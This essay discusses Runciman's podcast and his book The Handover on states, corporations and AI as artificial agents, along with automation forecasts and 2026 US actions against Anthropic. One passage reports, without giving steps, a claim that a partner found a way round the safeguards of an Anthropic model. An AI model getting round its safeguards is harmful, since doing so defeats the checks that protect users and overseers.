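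Frey was better known for estimating, with Michael Osborne in *The Future of Employment* (2013), that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether computers could do each of 70 occupations, then trained a model on those judgements and used it to score 702 occupations. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn looked instead at the tasks that individual workers do. They put the American figure at 9%, because many people in occupations rated high-risk spend part of their day on tasks that are hard to automate.

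So far, companies have blamed AI for relatively few job losses, and nothing like Harari's "useless class" has appeared. In *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, Fortune (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such losses between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. The count leaves out hiring that AI prevented, and may include cuts that companies would have made anyway. Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, though a redundant graphic designer can't easily become an electrician.

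Goldman sees pressure on jobs in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. Frey and Osborne had given graphic designers only an 8% chance of automation, because they expected creative work to be hard for computers. Naughton was more accurate in 2015, when he told Runciman that white-collar jobs would go next. Any political backlash against AI may therefore start among white-collar workers rather than the factory workers in Frey's study.

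The panel also discussed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody whether or not they work. Jeremy Cherfas, a listener who posted notes on the episode, was struck by Foroohar's explanation that libertarians like the idea because it leaves everything to individuals, who don't buy better schools or bus services. Frey objected that people get their sense of worth from their jobs, but Cherfas wasn't persuaded.

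### Politicians and the Chinese comparison

The Bristol panel also considered whether any democratic politician had policies that could control the big companies. Elizabeth Warren, then running for the Democratic presidential nomination, wanted to stop the largest companies from selling their own products on marketplaces they ran, and to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Jeremy Corbyn's Labour Party had just promised free broadband for every home, partly paid for by a tax on multinationals. Under Labour's plan, the state would have run the cables, but Facebook and Google would still have controlled what people saw through them. Warren and Corbyn both lost, so neither could carry out their plans.

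Governments did stop one project that raised concern on the podcast. In July 2019 Talking Politics asked whether anyone could stop Facebook's planned currency, Libra. Regulators objected, partners including Visa and Mastercard left, and the project sold its assets in January 2022. In 2026 the American government went further and made Anthropic withdraw two AI models for nearly three weeks. It seems easier to block a new product than to change a service that billions of people already use.

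In 2019, many people argued that China was winning in AI because it had more data. Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor, made this case in *AI Superpowers* (2018). But large language models learn mainly from text that companies in many countries can collect. Training them also takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and in October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of these chips to China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

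By late 2026, China was much closer to the United States in models than the gap between those two data centres would suggest, though it was not winning. Chinese companies have done a lot with fewer chips. They make the best models that anyone can download and run, which are some months behind the strongest American ones.

### The view from January 2022

In *The Next Big Thing*, Runciman and Naughton (2022) returned to China during a wider conversation about where technology was heading, which began with Zuckerberg's metaverse. According to the Talking Points, the metaverse continued existing trends and appealed to people like Zuckerberg partly because it bypassed government regulation. A company that owned the whole world its users were in would have been hard to regulate, but few people wanted to use the metaverse. Meta's virtual-reality division lost $13.7 billion in 2022, and the following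 January the University of Oxford released a podcast episode called *Is the metaverse doomed?* (2023).

The Talking Points also include the question of whether technology was in "a kind of lull". They mention the internet of things (everyday objects with an internet connection) and blockchain (the shared record-keeping system behind cryptocurrencies), but not AI. On the day the episode came out, OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a set of language models it had trained with human feedback to follow instructions. Its testers preferred one version's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Ten months later, OpenAI used much the same method to make ChatGPT. AI research was not in a lull, but anyone waiting for a new consumer product could easily have thought it was.

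Runciman and Naughton's most difficult subject was whether data could give autocrats the reliable information they lack. Officials who fear punishment hide bad news from a ruler, and citizens hide their opinions. In principle, a ruler with access to everyone's messages, purchases and movements could learn both without asking either group.

Evidence from China partly supports this. King, Pan and Roberts found in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013) that censors left much harsh criticism online and concentrated on posts that might lead to street protests. Officials can therefore still read these complaints. Beraja, Kao and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that local unrest led Chinese authorities to buy more facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Reducing unrest helps a government stay in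 power, but it may also leave the government less well informed, because protests are among the clearest signs that a policy has failed.

During the pandemic, China's government could follow people's movements through the health apps on their phones, yet it kept its strict Covid policy until protests broke out in several cities in November 2022, then dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. The apps recorded where people had been, which is a poor guide to how much longer they would put up with staying at home. Still, China's leaders may have known how angry people were and thought they could ignore it.

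## Are states and corporations already a kind of AI, as Runciman argues?

In *The Handover*, Runciman (2023) calls states, corporations and AI systems artificial agents, but he decides that the state isn't really a robot or an AI. He claims that people have lived with artificial agents for more than three hundred years, and that this experience should help them deal with the newest kind.

### Where the idea came from

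Runciman wrote about the state as a person long before the podcast. His first book, *Pluralism and the Personality of the State* (1997), covers English thinkers who argued a century ago over whether a church, a trade union or a state has a personality of its own. In *What Kind of Person Is Hobbes's State?* (2000), he disagreed with the historian Quentin Skinner about how the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes understood the state. Hobbes wrote that even a bridge can count as a person if somebody appoints an overseer to act for it. Runciman argued that the state is similarly a person by fiction, because people agree to treat the ruler's actions as the state's.

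By 2017 Runciman was comparing states with computers. That December he gave a talk called *States, corporations, thinking machines* at NIPS, the leading machine-learning conference (Runciman, 2017). The introduction to *The Handover* has a similar title, "States, Corporations, Robots". In *How Democracy Ends* (2018), he described Hobbes's state as a kind of robot. He also presented technology as one of three ways democracy might fail, along with coups and catastrophes, and thought Mark Zuckerberg a bigger threat to American democracy than Donald Trump.

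The clearest link to the podcast dates from January 2020. Azeem Azhar was a guest on Talking Politics on the 19th, and three days later he released an interview with Runciman, *Superintelligence Already Rules the World* (2020), on his own podcast. Its description introduces Runciman as the host of Talking Politics and summarises the argument of his later book, that corporations and states are artificial decision-making machines that have existed for hundreds of years. The title goes further than Runciman did in the book, where he wrote that Hobbes's state is "no smarter than the rest of us".

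There is also a documented link to *History of Ideas*, which opened with Hobbes and became Runciman's book *Confronting Leviathan* in 2021. The link to the other technology episodes is mostly thematic. For example, Frischmann worried about machine-like people, and Runciman ends his introduction with "machine-like versions of human beings", but that doesn't show that he got the idea from Frischmann. Runciman had given the NIPS talk before 19 of the podcast's 25 technology episodes came out.

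### From Hobbes to a second Singularity

Hobbes began *Leviathan* (1651) by comparing bodies with machines. He reasoned that if the heart is a spring and the joints are wheels, people can also build an "Artificiall Man", the state, larger and stronger than a natural one, to protect them. Hobbes had seen the English Civil War and thought groups tended to be stupider than their members, so he didn't expect the state to be clever. He wanted it to keep working even with a fool in charge.

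Runciman therefore disagrees with the historian of science George Dyson, who reads *Leviathan* as an early description of something like a neural network that combines many minds into one. Hobbes never wrote that the state could think. According to Runciman, the state's superhuman power lies in what it can do.

Corporations, too, can act on a scale that no individual could manage. Runciman gave the example of Amazon in a November 2023 conversation with the journalist Helen Lewis (Lewis and Runciman, *Lewis-Runciman transcript*). Selling books by post was an old idea, and Jeff Bezos's talent was for building a company that could do it on an enormous scale. Corporations can also outlive the people who run them. Runciman writes that all of them must die eventually, and only about four in ten new British businesses last five years. Profile Books therefore goes too far when it claims, in its online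 summary of *The Handover*, that they "need never die".

Rome and the Catholic Church were also powerful and long-lived, but Runciman thinks modern states and corporations are more like machines because people can copy them. A similar design works in very different places, such as Denmark and South Korea. North and South Korea are a better example than the one he chose, because they were one country until 1945 and became a poor state and a rich one, which suggests that the design matters a great deal.

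Runciman calls the change that followed the "First Singularity". Futurists use "the Singularity" for a moment when advances in machines change what it is to be human. Runciman thinks something comparable has already happened, because over the past two centuries economies grew after millennia of near stagnation and life expectancy more than doubled. He says only that modern states and corporations "facilitated" this change, and he lists the scientific revolution, capitalism and luck among the other explanations. These explanations all overlap, so it is hard to say how much the state contributed.

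A Second Singularity would be the transformation that AI might bring. The Kirkus review of *The Handover* explains the terms differently, with machines doing people's work in the first phase and their thinking in the second. That puts both phases in the future and leaves out Runciman's point that people have already been through one singularity.

The last step of the argument is that states and corporations will compete to control AI, but could also cooperate with it and leave people out. Runciman gave Lewis the example of a confrontation between China and the United States over Taiwan. In a game of chicken, each side wants the other to believe that it won't swerve. A government could make its threats more convincing by removing the people who might hesitate to carry them out, which gives it a reason to hand decisions about weapons to machines.

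### Who answers for a debt?

In 1946 Clement Attlee's government borrowed $3.75 billion from the United States. Britain made the last payment in December 2006, 39 years after Attlee died. The British state owed the money, rather than Attlee or Tony Blair, who was prime minister by then. Many of the taxpayers who repaid it weren't alive in 1946.

A company can owe money in its own name too, though its creditors have less protection. Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker, turned his business into a company in 1892 and kept almost all the shares. It soon failed, and the liquidator tried to make Salomon pay its debts. In 1896 the House of Lords ruled that the company was a separate legal person and that Salomon was not liable for what it owed, which left the unsecured creditors with nothing.

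Nobody can collect a debt from an AI system, which has no legal personality and no money. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay, and suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed in 2024 and ordered Air Canada to compensate him.

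The publisher's description of *The Handover* on Apple Books defines states and corporations by their ability to make their own choices and "sustain the consequences". AI systems can make choices, but somebody else has to bear the consequences. If a company with few assets ran an AI system that caused a large loss, the victims could sue the company and still go unpaid, like Salomon's unsecured creditors.

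### People who can refuse

Steve Donoghue attacks the comparison in Open Letters Review's *The Handover by David Runciman*. He is right about the main difference, which is that states and corporations consist of people and can't exist without them, while AI increasingly operates without the people who made it. But he is wrong to doubt that anyone ever created a corporation to make lives safer, because people founded mutual insurance companies for that purpose.

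OpenAI's board had just fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, when Runciman spoke to Lewis. Runciman thought this showed that an organisation's internal structure mattered as much as "the algorithm inside the machine and the brain inside the humans". Altman could be the smartest person in the world, but he had lost a majority on a six-person board. He had his job back within five days, after more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. The board had the formal power to fire Altman, but little of the company would have been left without its staff.

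AI systems also refuse some requests, but mainly because their developers trained them to, and every copy of a model has had the same training. When a government gives a bad order to a thousand officials, each may refuse as a matter of conscience, but a single mistake in training could make a thousand copies of one model all obey it.

Runciman is aware of this, and writes that states and corporations have not yet entirely escaped their human origins, but that thinking machines may change that. Donoghue's objection therefore weakens his analogy but strengthens his warning, because a ruler who no longer needs clerks and soldiers has much less reason to care whether they would refuse.

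Merion West's *The Handover*, a teasing but admiring review, criticizes Runciman for ignoring civil disobedience and protest when he discusses how independently institutions can act from their members. This is a serious omission, because protest is one of the few ways that people outside an institution can stop it. Strikers can close a port, but it isn't clear how they could stop a fully automated one.

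### Whose artificial agent?

Oliver Eagleton, an editor at the *New Left Review*, makes a more political objection in *David Runciman's armchair politics* (Eagleton, 2023), published in the *New Statesman*. He argues that the liberal state served a particular class, opening markets and securing cheap labour by force, and denies that it ever stood above society and kept order for everyone's benefit. He also asks whether the "we" who handed over control includes the millions of Indians who died as a result of British colonialism.

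Runciman includes colonial exploitation in a list of the horrors that states and corporations have caused. But he also writes that the human parts of Hobbes's artificial man "join in willingly", which was not true of people in the colonies. In his first chapter, he distinguishes groups that decide things together from groups whose members serve only as building material, such as the slaves who built the pyramids. The second kind of group is a better description of people in the colonies.

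Eagleton's point about class is compatible with the idea of an artificial agent, since a machine can work well for its owner, but it changes what people should learn from the history. If states mostly served whoever controlled them, people should first ask who controls AI, as Zuboff asked about Google.

Eagleton also complains that Runciman never properly defines "artificial" and uses it as if it meant "collective". Runciman's account of Hobbes suggests a definition. A person, in the old sense, is anything that wears a mask, so that other people attribute actions to it. A state is artificial in this sense because officials perform its acts and people agree to count them as the state's. An AI system doesn't need that agreement. The British state would cease to exist if everybody stopped believing in it, but a computer program would keep running. This is the most important weakness in the analogy,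 so the history of the state offers limited help with AI.

Blake Smith is more favourable in *Cyborgs Old & New*, published in the *Literary Review*. He thinks states and corporations offer both a model for understanding AI and the best means of restraining it. He calls them "artificial intelligences", a term Runciman avoids for Hobbes's state. But Smith also thinks that states and corporations are now using AI in ways that undermine people's freedom, and that they look unlikely to keep it under control. People would therefore have to repair these institutions before relying on them to restrain AI.

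A related comparison leads the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi to reject talk of a Singularity. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they trace such talk to 1990s science fiction and deny that human-level AI would produce a "truly post-human bureaucracy". Sahay (2026), in *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, explains that Farrell sees AI, like markets and bureaucracies, as a simplified picture of a complex society. A market price, for instance, reduces what thousands of buyers and sellers know to one number. This is a good description of a language model that has learned from people's writing. It fits AI agents less well because they also act on what they have learned, so Runciman's emphasis on action is more useful for understanding them.

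### The American government and Anthropic

In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly a state could still restrain a technology company. Rozenshtein (2026) describes the case in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written for the national security law publication *Lawfare*. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to the company, it ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national, including its own employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

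Runciman had told Lewis that even the richest technology companies lack the armies and currencies that states have. The government needed neither for this order, which probably relied on export regulations that let the department impose a licence requirement by letter, without consulting anyone first. Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible but doubted that it covered people using a model over the internet.

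On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the government had approved a wider launch. Adam Conner calls this arrangement licensing in all but name in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress. The centre is a left-leaning think tank and a strong critic of Trump, but the sequence of events supports Conner's description. Trump's executive order of 2 June had stated that it created no licensing requirement, and an analysis in Just Security pointed out that he couldn't lawfully have created one without authority from Congress.

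All this supports Runciman's view that the state is still the stronger agent, but it fits less well with his idea of an impersonal machine that works the same way whoever is in charge. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a dangerous way round Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the weakness was narrow, that the software flaws it exposed were minor and already known, and that rival models could find them too. The company was also fighting the Pentagon in court, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the order.

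A state can treat everyone alike only if its officials have general rules to apply. In August the US government reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" for the most capable models but kept it secret. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI ...* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. A company can't check whether officials are following rules it hasn't seen. Runciman had warned Lewis that Trump was dangerous because he was "hyperpersonalizing the impersonal machine", and the secret framework fits that description better than it fits Hobbes's account of the state.

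It also shows that a state can restrain one company while working with another. OpenAI signed a contract to supply AI for the Defense Department's classified systems a day after the government punished Anthropic for trying to negotiate its own terms, according to the Center for American Progress. Conner imagines the government secretly giving one political party early access to a new model before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard to find out under a secret system.

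Foreign developers soon exposed another limit on the government's power. Another Lawfare article reports that the day after the ban, the Chinese company Z.ai released a model that anyone could download and run on their own computers, promising access without borders. Even if a government can order a company to switch off a model on its own servers, it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

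### What Runciman would do about it

Runciman's main answer to Lewis was that whether AI does good or harm depends on how people design the institutions that control it. He used climate change as an example. He said about 100 companies are responsible, mostly indirectly, for roughly 70% of carbon emissions, though he wasn't sure of the figure. He thought it would be easier to "rewire" those companies than to change everybody's habits.

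The figure seems to come from *The Carbon Majors Database* (2017), by the environmental organisation CDP, which traced 71% of industrial greenhouse gas emissions since 1988 to 100 fossil fuel producers. But about nine-tenths of those emissions came from customers burning the fuel, and many of the largest producers belong to governments. Rewiring the producers would mean changing what people drive and how they heat their homes. Runciman conceded that it would be "very, very political". One advantage of controlling AI through its developers is that only a few companies make the strongest models, but the controls would also affect people who depend on those models.

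Runciman has returned to parts of this argument on his later podcast, *Past Present Future*. In July 2025 he and the philosopher Shannon Vallor discussed the myth that technology is value-free and that only its users are to blame. In October he asked the writer Sam Freedman whether democracy could cope with social media. The episode descriptions include the questions but not Runciman's answers, so *The Handover* is still the best guide to his views on AI.

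As Eagleton summarises it, that book ends with a choice. Governments could give AI more power and get better answers with less accountability, or involve the public more and get worse answers with more accountability. In a September 2025 episode relevant to this choice, Runciman talked to Claudia Chwalisz, who runs an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, about letting randomly chosen people deliberate on political questions. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge spent five weekends in 2016 and 2017 on abortion, hearing from experts and campaigners, and recommended changing the constitution. In 2018, 66% of voters agreed. Whether that was a better answer depends on one's view of abortion, but the public had a chance to see how the assembly reached it.
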